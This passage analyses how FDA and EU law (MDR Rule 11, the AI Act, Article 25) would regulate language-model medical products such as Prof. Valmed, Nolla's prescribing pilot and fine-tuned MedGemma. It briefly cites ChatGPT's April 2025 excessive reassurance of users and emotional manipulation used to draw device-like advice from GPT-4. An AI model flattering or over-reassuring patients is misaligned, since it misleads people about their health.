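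| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | The patient leaves out their other medicines, and the software has to ask |
| Clinical proficiency | Working with numbers | The patient types a clotting test result of 25 instead of 2.5 |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | A patient who reads with difficulty explains the advice back |
| Generalisability | Robustness | The patient asks the same question in ten different ways |
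| Generalisability | Performance across groups | Patients write in different dialects |
| Agentic ability | Planning and using tools safely | The booking system fails, and the software has to notice |

The last group applies only to products that carry out several steps or use other software. The safety group includes failures that a test of medical knowledge would miss. For example, FDA wants developers to check whether a product resists giving too much reassurance, similar to the problem with ChatGPT in April 2025. The scope tests include emotional manipulation, which is how Weissman and colleagues' overwhelmed intern got device-like advice from GPT-4.

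Improving some of the elements can worsen others. A developer can reduce missed emergencies by making the software send more people to hospital, and can keep it within scope by making it refuse more questions. FDA would count excessive escalation and excessive refusal as failures, but it has not suggested how many unnecessary hospital visits are acceptable for each emergency caught in time. Developers would presumably have to set that balance themselves and defend it.

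Lenz objects that FDA does not discuss how to write a specification for a product whose outputs vary. In ordinary device engineering, a manufacturer first specifies what the product must do, then derives the pass marks from that specification. Lenz thinks the question of how to write the specification arguably comes before how to test, and also doubts whether the terms "benchmarking" and "clinical confirmation" add much to the established terms, verification and validation. The objection about specifications is more serious, because a pass mark of 98% means little until the developer has defined a correct answer.

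Testing each group separately also multiplies the number of cases needed. If a developer needs 300 cases without a serious error to show that the serious error rate is below about 1%, showing this for speakers of each of five dialects takes 1,500.

FDA expects the people who grade the answers to be independent of both the applicant and the company that made the model, and it would expect the same of a language model used as a grader. On a plain reading, a developer whose product runs on GPT could not use another OpenAI model to grade its answers. Even a grader from a different vendor can overlook the same drug error. Innolitics suggests that human experts check a sample of the automated grades, and the neurologists' review of jAImes shows why that is worth the expense.

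Public benchmarks are a further problem, because models may have seen the questions during training and many now score too highly for the results to distinguish them. FDA asks whether qualified outside organisations could keep secret test sets and run some of the tests. Innolitics likes the idea of a common exam because reviewers could compare products directly. But it would also give every developer the same target, and a product could do well on it while failing on questions specific to its own patients. FDA is also considering tests tailored to the individual device.

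### Five ways to confirm performance in care

Since prepared cases cannot reproduce a clinic, FDA would add a second stage called clinical confirmation. It describes five approaches, which generally become more rigorous and expose patients to more risk as the list goes on:

- In a retrospective evaluation, the developer runs the product on questions that real patients have already asked.
- In a shadow deployment, the product runs during live care and the developer records its answers, but nobody treating the patient sees them.
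- Trained actors play patients in standardised interactions, as they do in medical exams.
- In clinician adjudication, qualified clinicians judge the product's handling of real cases, with or without knowing where each answer came from.
- A prospective study follows patients who use the product, sometimes in a randomised trial.

FDA says the second stage "might not require a prospective clinical study in every case". For the warfarin adviser, a shadow deployment would show whether its answers to real questions were sound, but not what patients would have done after reading them. Test sessions with actors could show whether people can use the product and whether it interprets what they say correctly. If UpDoc had run such sessions and published the results, outsiders might now know how often it mishears a glucose reading.

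The developer also needs something to compare the product with. For questions with no single right answer, FDA suggests either the consensus of a clinician panel or "a median clinician in practice". The second standard is easier to meet, because half of all clinicians fall below it. According to WSGR, FDA also asks whether the product should sometimes be compared with the care a patient would otherwise get, such as a delayed appointment or nothing at all. That comparison seems reasonable for a patient who has a problem with warfarin late at night. But that patient's alternative is increasingly a free general chatbot, and FDA would have little reason to approve a specialised product that only matches the chatbot.

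FDA concedes that these studies may lack the statistical power for traditional measures of effectiveness, and asks in Question 12 how developers should choose sample sizes. Lenz expects this to be the main difficulty, but considers the five methods reasonable and sees precedents for them among other devices.

### Less certainty before launch, more monitoring after

On page 19, FDA asks "whether it is appropriate to accept greater premarket uncertainty" in return for more monitoring. Innolitics thinks this is the most important sentence in the paper. Under such a trade, a developer could launch with less evidence if it then tested the product repeatedly, had independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watched for declining performance. FDA would expect the developer to repeat the benchmarking on a set schedule and after events such as a change of base model. FDA also asks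 whether other AI systems could do some of the supervising, and who would evaluate those systems.

Innolitics argues for relying less on studies before launch and more on monitoring afterwards. It says such a study tests one version of the model on one group of patients, months before anyone uses the product, and can bankrupt a small company before its first sale. Monitoring, it argues, continues while the product is in use and catches failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells this kind of work, but its argument is a good one for add-ons, because the model in the study may have been retired by the time most patients use the product.

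Monitoring finds an error only after a patient has received it, which is tolerable when errors are mild or quickly noticed. It is poorly suited to insulin advice, since one wrong dose can put someone in hospital before the weekly review. Relying on monitoring also requires FDA to act on what it finds, and taking a product away from patients who rely on it is harder than refusing it at the start. FDA may not be eager to rely on monitoring anyway. Lenz points out that earlier FDA guidance already allowed data gathered after launch to fill some gaps in the evidence for a device's effectiveness, but that the agency has been reluctant to accept this in practice.

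FDA also asks how to divide the work of monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and professional societies. An earlier FDA consultation on AI devices drew more than 100 comments on this subject. MedTech Dive reported that patients wanted stronger reporting after launch, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do it, and device companies wanted FDA to use its existing rules.

### A confidential file on the base model

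An add-on developer can test its own product but usually cannot tell FDA how the vendor trained the model inside it. FDA already handles similar cases through Device Master Files. A supplier sends confidential information about a component or material directly to FDA, and a device maker refers to that file in its own application with the supplier's permission. The agency now asks whether vendors and hosting platforms should be able to submit a Foundation Model Device Master File.

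The file could describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its guardrails, its known failures in health care, and how well it performs for different groups of patients. It could also include the vendor's promises about update notices and access to logs. The vendor would write the file once, and FDA's reviewers could use it for every product built on the model. Each developer would need the vendor's authorisation to refer to it.

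Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that filing would not authorise the model for any device use, and that each developer would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective. This follows from the principle that FDA tests the finished product. A model that works well with narrow instructions can be dangerous with careless ones, and nobody could tell from the vendor's file which kind a product uses.

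That leaves vendors with few reasons to file. In Question 25, FDA refers to their "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. A vendor would disclose its trade secrets and its promises about updates to a regulator without gaining permission to sell anything. If medical developers bring in only a small share of its revenue, losing a few of them costs it little. Innolitics thinks a file could still help a vendor win these developers from its competitors, because they would get through FDA's review more easily. This is plausible for a vendor that sells heavily to health care, but less so for a company that releases its weights for free and has no customers to win.

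Another drawback of the proposal is the confidentiality that might persuade vendors to take part. Hall Render explains that FDA could consider the information without the vendor disclosing it to each developer. Suppose the file records that the model tends to confuse two similarly named blood thinners. FDA's reviewer would know this, but the developer who has to write a filter for it might not. The file would improve FDA's review, but it might not improve the product unless the vendor also gave developers a summary of the failures to guard against. That summary would contain fewer trade secrets than the architecture does, and FDA could reasonably ask vendors to share it.

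### The comments

Patients, health care providers and device companies all commented on the FDA's discussion paper (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). RAPS found that their advice varied widely.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) submitted one of the more detailed industry letters, drawing on comments from members that include device makers, health systems and companies that make foundation models. The Chamber supports the two axes in principle but wants FDA to use them only to manage risk and decide how much evidence to ask for. It fears that the grid they form could become an unofficial classification system alongside the one Congress wrote.

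The Chamber also asks for objective criteria with worked examples. It agrees that "talk to your doctor" does not make advice less directive, but points out that manufacturers still can't tell from this what would lower a product's position on the grid. Without such criteria, two companies could describe similar products differently. Sharp boundaries on the grid might also lead companies to design their products around the boundaries instead of the risk. For example, the developer of the warfarin adviser could rewrite one instruction to reach a lower step and leave the patient with much the same advice.

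The Chamber opposes any presumption that a product is riskier because a patient reads it. It would instead assess the path from the output to a clinical decision, including whether a qualified person reviews the output and how urgent the matter is. A tool that collects points to discuss at a patient's next appointment differs from one that recommends changing a medicine today. That distinction is sound, but it supports FDA's concern as much as it answers it, because the path from advice to action is usually shortest when a patient reads the advice alone.

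The Chamber's last major objection is to the word "competency". It wants FDA to test defined tasks, such as gathering information or recognising when a patient needs urgent care, and to avoid implying that software has general, human-like ability. Most of FDA's ten elements are already close to such tasks, so the disagreement is partly about wording. The wording still matters for advertising, because a company that could say FDA had found its chatbot "clinically competent" would be claiming much more than the tests supported.

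Clinicians' organisations have focused more on who bears responsibility. The American Medical Association has called in general terms for oversight that depends on risk, protects patients and supports responsible innovation. Provider groups went further in October, asking FDA to hold technology companies responsible for how the products perform, as Vaidya reported. The grid makes this harder because the steps below full autonomy assume that a person decides or supervises, so a clinician whose approval lowers a product's risk ranking is doing safety work for its manufacturer.

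### Judging software like a doctor

The comparison with doctors also raises a legal objection. American states license doctors and decide what counts as practising medicine, while FDA regulates products. Federal law expressly prevents FDA's device rules from limiting a practitioner's authority to use a legally marketed device on a patient. If FDA examined software for clinical judgement, bedside manner and knowing when to refer patients, it would seem to be doing the states' job of deciding who is fit to practise.

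FDA could fairly reply that it would be testing a product against its intended use, as device law requires, and that the test would not license anybody. It also says it would adapt the medical model to that law. The objection becomes stronger as products move closer to acting alone. State law normally allows only licensed people to write prescriptions, so FDA's approval of software that writes them would not be enough to make the prescriptions valid.

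*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that a state-approved pilot began in Utah on 5 October, using software from Nolla Health that can issue a new acne prescription without a doctor's visit. The company says this is a first in the United States. The software can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions.

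According to Becker's, supervision in the Nolla pilot loosens in stages. The right-hand column is calculated with the rule of three from the discussion of updates, assuming that the physician would notice any serious error and finds none.

| Stage | What the physician does | Upper bound on serious errors by the end of the stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 100 patients | Approves every prescription | About 3% |
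| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards | About 0.6% |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

On FDA's grid, the software would start as a function that acts under supervision and end as one that acts almost alone, even if the software itself stayed the same. The possible harm stays fairly low throughout, as in FDA's example of antibiotics for strep throat, so acne is a sensible place to try accepting less certainty at the start in exchange for more checking later. The physician also checks most at the start, when the least is known about the software, which is better than launching first and sampling afterwards.

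The last stage gives much less protection against a new problem. If the weekly sample were 20 prescriptions and the rate of serious errors rose to 1%, the physician would have about an 18% chance of seeing one in a given week. The numbers would also be a weak basis for a riskier medicine. An upper bound of 0.6%, or six serious errors in every 1,000 prescriptions, may be acceptable for a skin cream but is probably too high for warfarin.

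State approval does not settle whether Nolla's software is a device under federal law, nor does it solve the problem of updates. The first 500 decisions are evidence only about the model that made them, so if Nolla replaces that model, the physician should go back to approving every prescription.

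## Prof. Valmed: a language model product under the EU Medical Device Regulation

Nolla's software operates in Utah with that state's permission. In the European Union, a product that advises on diagnosis or treatment usually needs a certificate from a notified body before it goes on sale. Prof. Valmed, which is built on a large language model, obtained one in April 2025.

A doctor types a question into Prof. Valmed in ordinary language, the software searches a library of medical documents, and a language model writes an answer with references. The manufacturer is a start-up of the same name from Langen, Germany. VDE's *Medical co-pilot* (2025), a press release from the German electrical engineering association that advised the start-up, reports that an unnamed notified body certified the product in Class IIb, the second highest of the EU's four classes. The founders, Vera Rödel and Heinz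 Wiendl, confirm the class in the release. VDE says the product is meant to help medical professionals diagnose illnesses and choose treatments.

Prof. Valmed's base model is less certain. In *Evaluating the First CE‐Marked LLM‐Based Chatbot for Evidence‐Based Neurology*, Kirschner, Epping and colleagues (2026) write that the company has not disclosed the model, but they also report, citing the consultancy Hardian Health, that the product is based on GPT-4. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a paper on misleading language about AI, names "ChatGPT4.0". If these reports are right, OpenAI is the model vendor.

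AIQ, a testing company that VDE founded with the state of Hesse, developed the software for the start-up. The start-up, which sells the product under its own name, is still the manufacturer.

### Five questions about the software

*Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025) sets out five questions for deciding whether software is a medical device. It was issued by the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which has members from every EU country and a chair from the European Commission. The guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Regulation means.

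| Question | Answer for Prof. Valmed |
| --- | --- |
| Does the product turn input data into output data? | Yes, a typed question becomes a written answer |
| Is it an accessory to another device, or does it control one? | No, so the remaining questions apply |
| Does it do more than store, send or simply search for information? | Yes, it writes an answer from what it finds |
| Does it do this for the benefit of individual patients? | Yes, when a doctor asks about a particular patient |
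| Does it have a medical purpose? | Yes, it supports diagnosis and treatment |

An add-on developer who wants to stay outside device law would probably dispute the third or fourth answer. "Simple search" covers library functions such as finding a document by its title. MDCG's May 2025 draft revision of its 2019 version adds that a search using natural language processing is no longer simple if it contributes to a medical purpose, which describes retrieval with a language model fairly well.

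The fourth question gives software more room to stay outside device law, because software that only provides scientific literature or general treatment pathways does not count as acting for individual patients. A tool that finds studies of St John's wort could therefore fall outside the law. T-Systems, the Deutsche Telekom company that now helps to sell Prof. Valmed, says in its announcement *Certified AI supports physicians in diagnosis and treatment* (2026) that the product bases its recommendations on details such as the patient's age, gender and medical history, so it could not be excluded on this ground.

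The possible harm affects only the product's class, not the answers to these questions. The reader's profession does not affect the answers either, which is the largest difference from American law. One of MDCG's examples of a device is software in an electronic health record that recommends therapies to professionals and warns them of drug interactions in a particular patient. An add-on that tells a doctor whether a particular patient on warfarin can take St John's wort may therefore be a device in Europe even if it needs no clearance in the United States.

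### Rule 11 and the most dangerous question

Rule 11 sorts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment by the harm those decisions could cause:

- Class III, if a decision may cause death or an irreversible deterioration in someone's health.
- Class IIb, if it may cause a serious deterioration or lead to surgery.
- Class IIa in all other cases.

The rule has a separate branch for software that monitors the body's processes, and software that fits neither branch is Class I. Very little software is Class I, since MDCG thinks that practically all medical device software informs such decisions. If more than one class could apply, the manufacturer has to use the highest.

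Prof. Valmed covers every medical specialty, and its most dangerous use determines its class. Suppose a doctor asks it whether a patient on warfarin who has black stools can wait until Monday for an examination. If the answer is wrongly reassuring and the doctor follows it, the patient may bleed to death. Read literally, Rule 11 puts a product that answers such questions in Class III, but the notified body certified Prof. Valmed in Class IIb. The manufacturer of a Class III product would normally have to run a clinical investigation.

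The reasons for that decision are not public, but the doctor's role was probably one of them. MDCG refers manufacturers to a framework from the IMDRF, the regulators' forum, based on how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software's output contributes to the decision. The consultancy Cite Medical applies it to a diagnostic app in *Using the IMDRF Classification to Apply Rule 11*. Even for the most serious diseases, an app that informs a doctor of the options would be in Class IIa, and one that aids the diagnosis but leaves the decision to the doctor would be in Class IIb. An app that makes the diagnosis directly might be in Class III. Prof. Valmed fits the Class IIb description, and T-Systems stresses that responsibility always remains with the treating physician.

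The wording of Rule 11 only partly supports this argument, because it refers to the effect of the decision, not to who makes it. MDCG puts a program that analyses images for melanoma in Class III because it informs a cancer diagnosis, even though a doctor presumably makes the final decision there too. MDCG softens the rule in its May 2025 draft by asking whether incorrect information is "reasonably likely" to lead to the harm. A manufacturer can then argue that doctors would catch most dangerous answers. This assumes that doctors read the answers carefully, which automation bias makes doubtful for a tool that is usually right.

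### How accurate is the certified product?

Three research teams tested Prof. Valmed in 2025. Kirschner and colleagues asked it each of 130 questions based on American neurology guidelines four times and compared the results with earlier tests of 16 other models or configurations. *Diagnostic performance of Prof. Valmed, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, and OpenEvidence in rheumatology* (Kremer, Langballe and colleagues, 2026) used 60 case descriptions that included many rare diseases. Inojosa, Ramezanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Education Research*, used 53 exam questions on multiple sclerosis. Their comparison included a custom GPT-4o assistant that retrieved passages from course materials.

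| Test | Prof. Valmed | Others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neurology questions, correct answers | 76.2% | Significantly better than 8 of the 16, significantly worse than 1 |
| Rheumatology cases, correct first diagnosis | 23.3% | ChatGPT-5 Thinking 26.7%, OpenEvidence 35.0% |
| Multiple sclerosis exam, correct answers | 91.3% of those it answered | GPT-4o 81.1%, custom assistant 86.8% |

The differences in the last two rows could be due to chance. The exam result also looks better than it is, because Inojosa and colleagues left out seven questions that Prof. Valmed did not answer. It answered 42 of the other 46 correctly, which is 79% of all 53 questions, slightly less than GPT-4o.

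A refusal can still be better for a patient than an answer. In the neurology test, Prof. Valmed refused three questions, all about diagnosing brain death, that none of the other models refused. Kirschner and colleagues think this may be a deliberate safety measure and an advantage in professional use. But 6.9% of its answers were wrong, a category that included potentially dangerous advice.

Certification therefore does not seem to have improved the product's answers, at least not in 2025. Kremer and colleagues note that certification is meant to secure risk management, traceability and quality control, and that it may lower benchmark scores a little. This is a reasonable defence, and exam questions are a poor way to measure those benefits. The defence would be more convincing if outsiders could see what the product had to achieve, but when Kirschner and colleagues wrote their paper, the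 methods and results of the tests behind the certificate were not public.

### The same product in the United States

If the start-up offered Prof. Valmed to American doctors, it could try to use the exclusion for decision support software. The 2025 version would have met the first of the four criteria, on images and signals, because it accepted only text. Its library, which T-Systems says contains more than 2.5 million curated and validated documents, also suits the second criterion, on the kind of medical information involved. The product could probably meet the third criterion because it makes recommendations to professionals, though an answer that recommends only one treatment might depend on FDA's enforcement discretion.

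The fourth criterion, that doctors can review the basis of a recommendation, is the hardest to meet. Prof. Valmed links its answers to sources, but Kremer and colleagues found that it frequently cited documents that appeared unrelated to the case, often drug information sheets. A doctor cannot check a diagnosis against a document that does not discuss it. Urgent questions are also a problem, because a product for all specialties will receive some about sepsis and stroke.

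In the United States, a text-only version with reliable citations and a block on emergencies would have a fair chance of needing no clearance. In Europe, that version would still need certification by a notified body. The newer version, which can read patient records, has a weaker case for avoiding US clearance because those records may contain ECG traces and similar data.

### Who draws the line between modules

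Many programs have both medical and non-medical functions. A hospital system might send invoices, store records and calculate chemotherapy doses, but only the part that calculates doses is a medical device. MDCG allows the manufacturer to treat such functions as separate modules and certify only the medical ones. The manufacturer sets the boundaries between modules and must tell users which parts carry the CE mark.

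The June 2025 revision makes it harder to draw that boundary too narrowly. In MDCG's example, a medical module works through the screen of a non-medical program. The manufacturer must include that screen when it evaluates the module's usability and clinical performance, even though the other program is not a device. In the May draft, MDCG also tells manufacturers to consider how the software gets its input and presents its output.

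Prof. Valmed's base model writes the medical answer, so the developer could not leave it outside the assessment as a general-purpose module and treat only the retrieval library, instructions and filter as the medical module. According to the draft, a manufacturer should not exclude functions that the medical software needs to operate. The developer would have to assess the base model's behaviour as part of the device, much as FDA wants developers to test the finished product. The base model's vendor would not become a manufacturer as a result, since it never intended its model for this use.

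Under the revised guidance, the assessment of a product like UpDoc should include the conversation as well as the fixed dosing logic, because a misheard glucose reading can lead to a dangerous dose. The boundary between the two does look more natural in such a product, and its developer could call the dosing logic the device and the conversation just a way to enter data.

Prof. Valmed is also becoming a module in other companies' products. *Empower healthcare professionals with trusted AI-supported clinical decision-making*, a listing in SAP's online store, offers a programming interface for building Prof. Valmed into other health care applications. Suppose a practice management program shows the answers in a narrow side panel that cuts off the last paragraph, which contains a warning and the references. The doctor would not see them, even though the certified module worked as designed.

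Prof. Valmed's manufacturer can hardly test every program that might connect to its product. It could specify what each program must display, test a few typical ones, and refuse access to companies that do not comply. It is uncertain whether a notified body would accept this, because MDCG guidance does not address a module with dozens of different host programs.

### Changing someone else's device

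Responsibility can also move to another party after a device reaches the market. Under Article 16 of the Regulation, a distributor, an importer or anyone else takes on the manufacturer's obligations by doing any of the following:

- Supplying the device under their own name or trade mark. A distributor or importer can avoid this through an agreement that keeps the original manufacturer on the label and responsible for the device.
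- Changing the intended purpose of a device that is already on the market or in use.
- Modifying such a device so that its compliance with the rules may be affected.

A hospital that opened Prof. Valmed to patients on its website would change its intended purpose, because the certified product is for professionals. A clinic chain that rewrote the standing instructions to make the product refuse fewer questions would probably fall under the last provision. Because that provision says "may be affected", nobody would have to prove that the answers had become worse. Choosing among settings that the manufacturer has provided and tested should be legally safe. A hospital that alters a device only for its own patients might also qualify for a separate exemption for devices made in-house.

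Article 16 does not apply to a developer who builds a medical add-on for GPT, because GPT is not a medical device. The developer is instead the manufacturer of a new device.

The case is harder when a vendor updates the base model inside a certified product. If the product uses a model name that the vendor can point to a new version, the update literally modifies a device already in use, and the vendor is not its manufacturer. The vendor would reply that it changed its own general service and that the manufacturer chose to depend on it. This reply seems stronger, because the vendor may not know the device exists. The manufacturer therefore cannot count on Article 16 to shift responsibility for an update, which is another reason to use a fixed version.

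### Stores for apps and custom assistants

In June 2025 MDCG also published MDCG 2025-4, guidance on online stores. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-4* (2026) explains that a manufacturer places a medical app on the market by uploading it, and that the listing must show certain regulatory information before anyone downloads the app. According to Sideri's *EU Medical Device Software* (2025), a store that hosts other companies' apps is an intermediary service provider, but it becomes a distributor or importer if it takes ownership of the software and then makes it available to users.

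The difference matters because device law requires a distributor to check that a device has its CE mark and declaration of conformity, and forbids it to supply a device that it has reason to believe breaks the rules. Hospitals may be affected as well as companies that run app stores. Casus Consulting notes that a hospital may become a distributor or importer if it offers an app to clinicians outside its own organisation.

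Model vendors have a different kind of store, where a user writes instructions for a general model, uploads some documents, and publishes the result as a custom assistant. One example is the multiple sclerosis assistant in Inojosa and colleagues' study, which was built with OpenAI's GPT builder from about 516 megabytes of lecture scripts, guidelines and teaching materials, and was open to the public. An assistant for students would normally have no medical purpose. If the makers of the multiple sclerosis assistant had presented it as a way to choose treatments for patients, they would have been manufacturers and would have needed a notified body, even though anyone can set up such an assistant in an afternoon.

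It is unclear whether the vendor would then be a distributor, because the guidance deals with apps. The vendor has not taken ownership of the assistant, since the instructions and documents still belong to the person who wrote them, and this counts in its favour. But according to OpenRegulatory's summary of the guidance, a platform can become a distributor when it directly supplies the software. The vendor is more likely to meet that test than an ordinary app store, which delivers a program that another company wrote. A store of custom assistants runs the vendor's own model each time a user asks a question, and the assistant's maker has added only text.

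Vendors could reduce the risk by asking makers to declare whether an assistant has a medical purpose and refusing any that has one but lacks a CE mark. Casus Consulting reports that the guidance similarly recommends app stores keep medical device apps apart from health apps with no medical purpose. But if the vendor decides which model the assistant runs on, a declaration would still leave the maker unable to promise a notified body that the tested product will stay the same.

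### The proposed revision

On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed to simplify the Regulation. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must agree on the text before it becomes law. In March 2026 the law firm Simmons & Simmons wrote in *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR* that adoption was expected by the summer. Covington did not expect any changes to take effect until at least the end of 2026. It is unclear how far the proposal has progressed since then, so developers should plan around the current rules.

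Lawyers disagree about what the proposal would do to Rule 11. The German firm Gleiss Lutz calls it a fundamental change, because software for diagnosis or treatment would generally start in Class I, where most manufacturers need no notified body. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* calls the changes modest and predicts that almost all medical software will stay in Class IIa or higher. Both could be right if software starts in Class I but exceptions cover most conditions that people see a doctor about.

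On either reading, Prof. Valmed is unlikely to be placed in Class I while it answers questions about life-threatening illness. The change would matter more to a narrow add-on, such as one that helps physiotherapists choose exercises for back pain. A lower class could also reduce such a product's obligations under the EU's AI Act. According to a European Parliament summary, the European Medicines Agency would help national authorities coordinate their decisions on disputed classifications. They could usefully start by agreeing on whether a doctor's involvement is enough to keep an all-specialty product out of Class III.

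The proposal would also bring change control plans into EU law. RAPS reports that a manufacturer and a notified body could agree on specific changes in advance, and the manufacturer could then make them without prior notification. A Commission official told RAPS that this was meant to make it easier to change software, including AI. Kirschner and colleagues warn that a significant change to the model may currently require a new assessment, so certified products may fall behind. Their results suggest that these products could then perform worse than newer alternatives, since the only configuration that clearly beat Prof. Valmed used a newer kind of model that reasons before it answers.

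New editions of guidelines would be easy to include in Prof. Valmed's plan. If the product does run on GPT-4, a plan for replacing the base model is more urgent, and the notified body would then face the same difficulty as FDA in judging a switch to a model that does not exist yet.

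## Fine-tuning an open medical model: duties under the EU AI Act

If Prof. Valmed runs on GPT-4, its manufacturer depends on OpenAI to keep that model available. A developer can avoid part of this dependence by downloading a model and training it further. Google publishes MedGemma, a version of its Gemma models with extra medical training, for this purpose. Suppose a company fine-tunes the 27-billion-parameter version to recommend treatments to doctors in EU hospitals. Under Rule 11, the resulting adviser would need assessment by a notified body, as Prof. Valmed did. It would also fall under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which gives the company and Google separate duties.

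The example uses the MedGemma models of 2025, because a product now in certification probably started from one of them. *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) announced a successor on 3 December 2026. Google trained it to parse electronic health records and medical literature, according to *Google deepens clinical AI push with new open model for developers* (Hughes, 2026).

### What Google leaves to the developer

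Google's *MedGemma 1 model card* presents the model as a starting point for health care software, which developers have to adapt and validate for their own purpose. Google does not intend the outputs to inform diagnosis or treatment directly. The adviser's whole purpose is to inform treatment, so the company building it has to rely on its own tests.

Google's results for MedGemma would be weak evidence for the adviser. The text-only 27-billion-parameter version answered 87.7% of the MedQA exam questions correctly in a single attempt, compared with 74.9% for the Gemma 3 model it is based on. But Google has not evaluated MedGemma in conversations of several turns, ran its safety tests mainly in English, and warns that the model may be more sensitive to the wording of a prompt than Gemma 3 is. These limits all matter to a hospital in Portugal or Poland. The test on patient records used synthetic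 records for only 19 patients, with 200 questions about each. Google also recommends validating on unpublished data, because MedGemma's training data may have included public test questions.

The licence adds legal conditions. The Decoder's *Google's MedGemma 1.5 brings 3D CT and MRI analysis* reports that using the weights for direct diagnosis or treatment requires approval as a medical device. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* are slightly less strict, requiring a developer who distributes a modified model to seek health regulators' authorisation only "when applicable". The adviser needs certification on either reading, but a literature tool outside device law would not need approval under Google's terms. The company must also include Google's use restrictions in its contracts with hospitals, even if it only offers the adviser as a hosted service.

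One restriction in the licence forbids any use that could lead a regulator to consider Google the "manufacturer" of a medical device. The risk is small for the adviser, since the company sells it under its own name. However, Google may end the licence if it reasonably determines that a regulator may take that view, and the company would then have to delete every copy, including its fine-tuned version. A developer that has downloaded the weights can keep using them after the vendor retires the model, but only while it has the legal right to do so. A manufacturer planning to keep a device on the market for ten years should try to negotiate that clause.

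Google also disclaims all warranties and requires developers to cover its losses if their use of the model injures someone. This requirement divides costs between Google and the developer but does not determine what an injured patient can claim.

### Two layers of duty

Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an independent body to assess the product. The adviser is high-risk because the Medical Device Regulation is on that list and requires a notified body to assess it.

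MDCG 2025-6, a set of questions and answers that MDCG and the European Artificial Intelligence Board published in June 2025, explains how the two laws fit together. According to the guidance, the device class determines whether a product is high-risk under the AI Act, and being high-risk does not raise the device class. A product in the lowest class that needs no notified body is therefore not high-risk under Article 6(1). The same should apply to a version of MedGemma that a hospital fine-tunes only for its own patients under the exemption for devices made in-house, even if it gives the same advice as a high-risk product.

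The company is the adviser's "provider", the Act's term for whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. It must manage risks, control the quality of its data, write technical documentation, keep logs, design the product so people can oversee it, and show that the product is accurate, robust and secure. It also needs a quality management system. The hospital is the "deployer" and has lighter duties, such as following the instructions and assigning competent staff to oversee the product.

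The data duty is awkward for a company that builds on someone else's model. A company that fine-tunes Gemma 3, for example, can check every example in its own training set but not the text Google used to train the original model. It can at least make sure its test cases reflect European patients, languages and prescribing habits.

Google's duties concern the base model, which the Act calls a general-purpose AI model. Under the indicative test in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model usually qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate language, unless it lacks general abilities. MedGemma easily passes the first part, and its medical training has not removed Gemma's wide range of abilities.

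Article 53 requires Google to document the model for the authorities, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Google must also give developers documentation on the model's intended tasks, technical specifications, integration requirements and training data. This is better for developers than the voluntary file FDA has suggested, because the information goes to the company that has to build the safeguards. But Article 53 does not require Google to test for dangerous drug advice, so complete documentation may still omit warfarin.

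Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties, including the documentation for developers. The Commission limits this exemption to licences that allow free access, use, modification and distribution. Anyone who accepts Google's terms can download MedGemma, but Google restricts its uses and can end the licence, so the exemption probably does not apply.

| | The adviser | MedGemma |
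| --- | --- | --- |
| Category in the AI Act | High-risk AI system | General-purpose AI model |
| Responsible party | The company | Google |
| Supervisor | National authorities | The Commission's AI Office |
| Duties apply from | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2027 for models released before 2 August 2025; otherwise on release |

Google released the 27-billion-parameter models in May and July 2025, just before the duties for new models began, so it has until August 2027 to comply for those. MedGemma 2 gets no such delay, so a developer choosing between them today can expect better documentation for MedGemma 2. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers who fail to supply this documentation.

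### Article 25 and the agreement with Google

The company is a provider because it sells its own system. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the Commission's updated text, lists three ways in which a hospital, distributor or anyone else can also become the provider of a high-risk system:

- They put their own name or trade mark on it, unless a contract allocates the duties differently.
- They make a substantial modification to it, and it remains high-risk.
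- They change the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

The list resembles Article 16 of the Medical Device Regulation, but its last item also covers products that were never medical devices. For example, a company that offers a general chat assistant to hospitals for treatment advice becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

The assistant's original provider must then cooperate with the new one. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, made this duty more specific. The original provider must supply adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and give targeted access for testing. The duty doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Providers can therefore avoid it with one sentence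 in their terms of use, and many probably will.

Because MedGemma is a model rather than a finished system, the paragraph on supplier agreements matters more to our company. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and any supplier of an AI model used in it to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but the exemption excludes general-purpose AI models, so Google would need an agreement with the company even if MedGemma's licence counted as open source. The Omnibus also allows fines for breaking this rule.

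Google's terms of use are already a written agreement, but they contain no promise of technical access or help, and they include a clause stating that they are the whole agreement between the parties. The model card supplies some of the necessary information, though Google has not promised to keep it up to date for any particular device. A standard annex for developers of certified products would be more realistic than thousands of negotiated contracts. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms, which could serve as a starting point.

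### The one-third guideline

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the company may now have a new general-purpose model and the same duties as Google. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Act does not specify who is responsible after such a change. Under the Commission's July 2025 *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, someone who modifies a model becomes a model provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

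A standard approximation gives the number of operations needed to train a model:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

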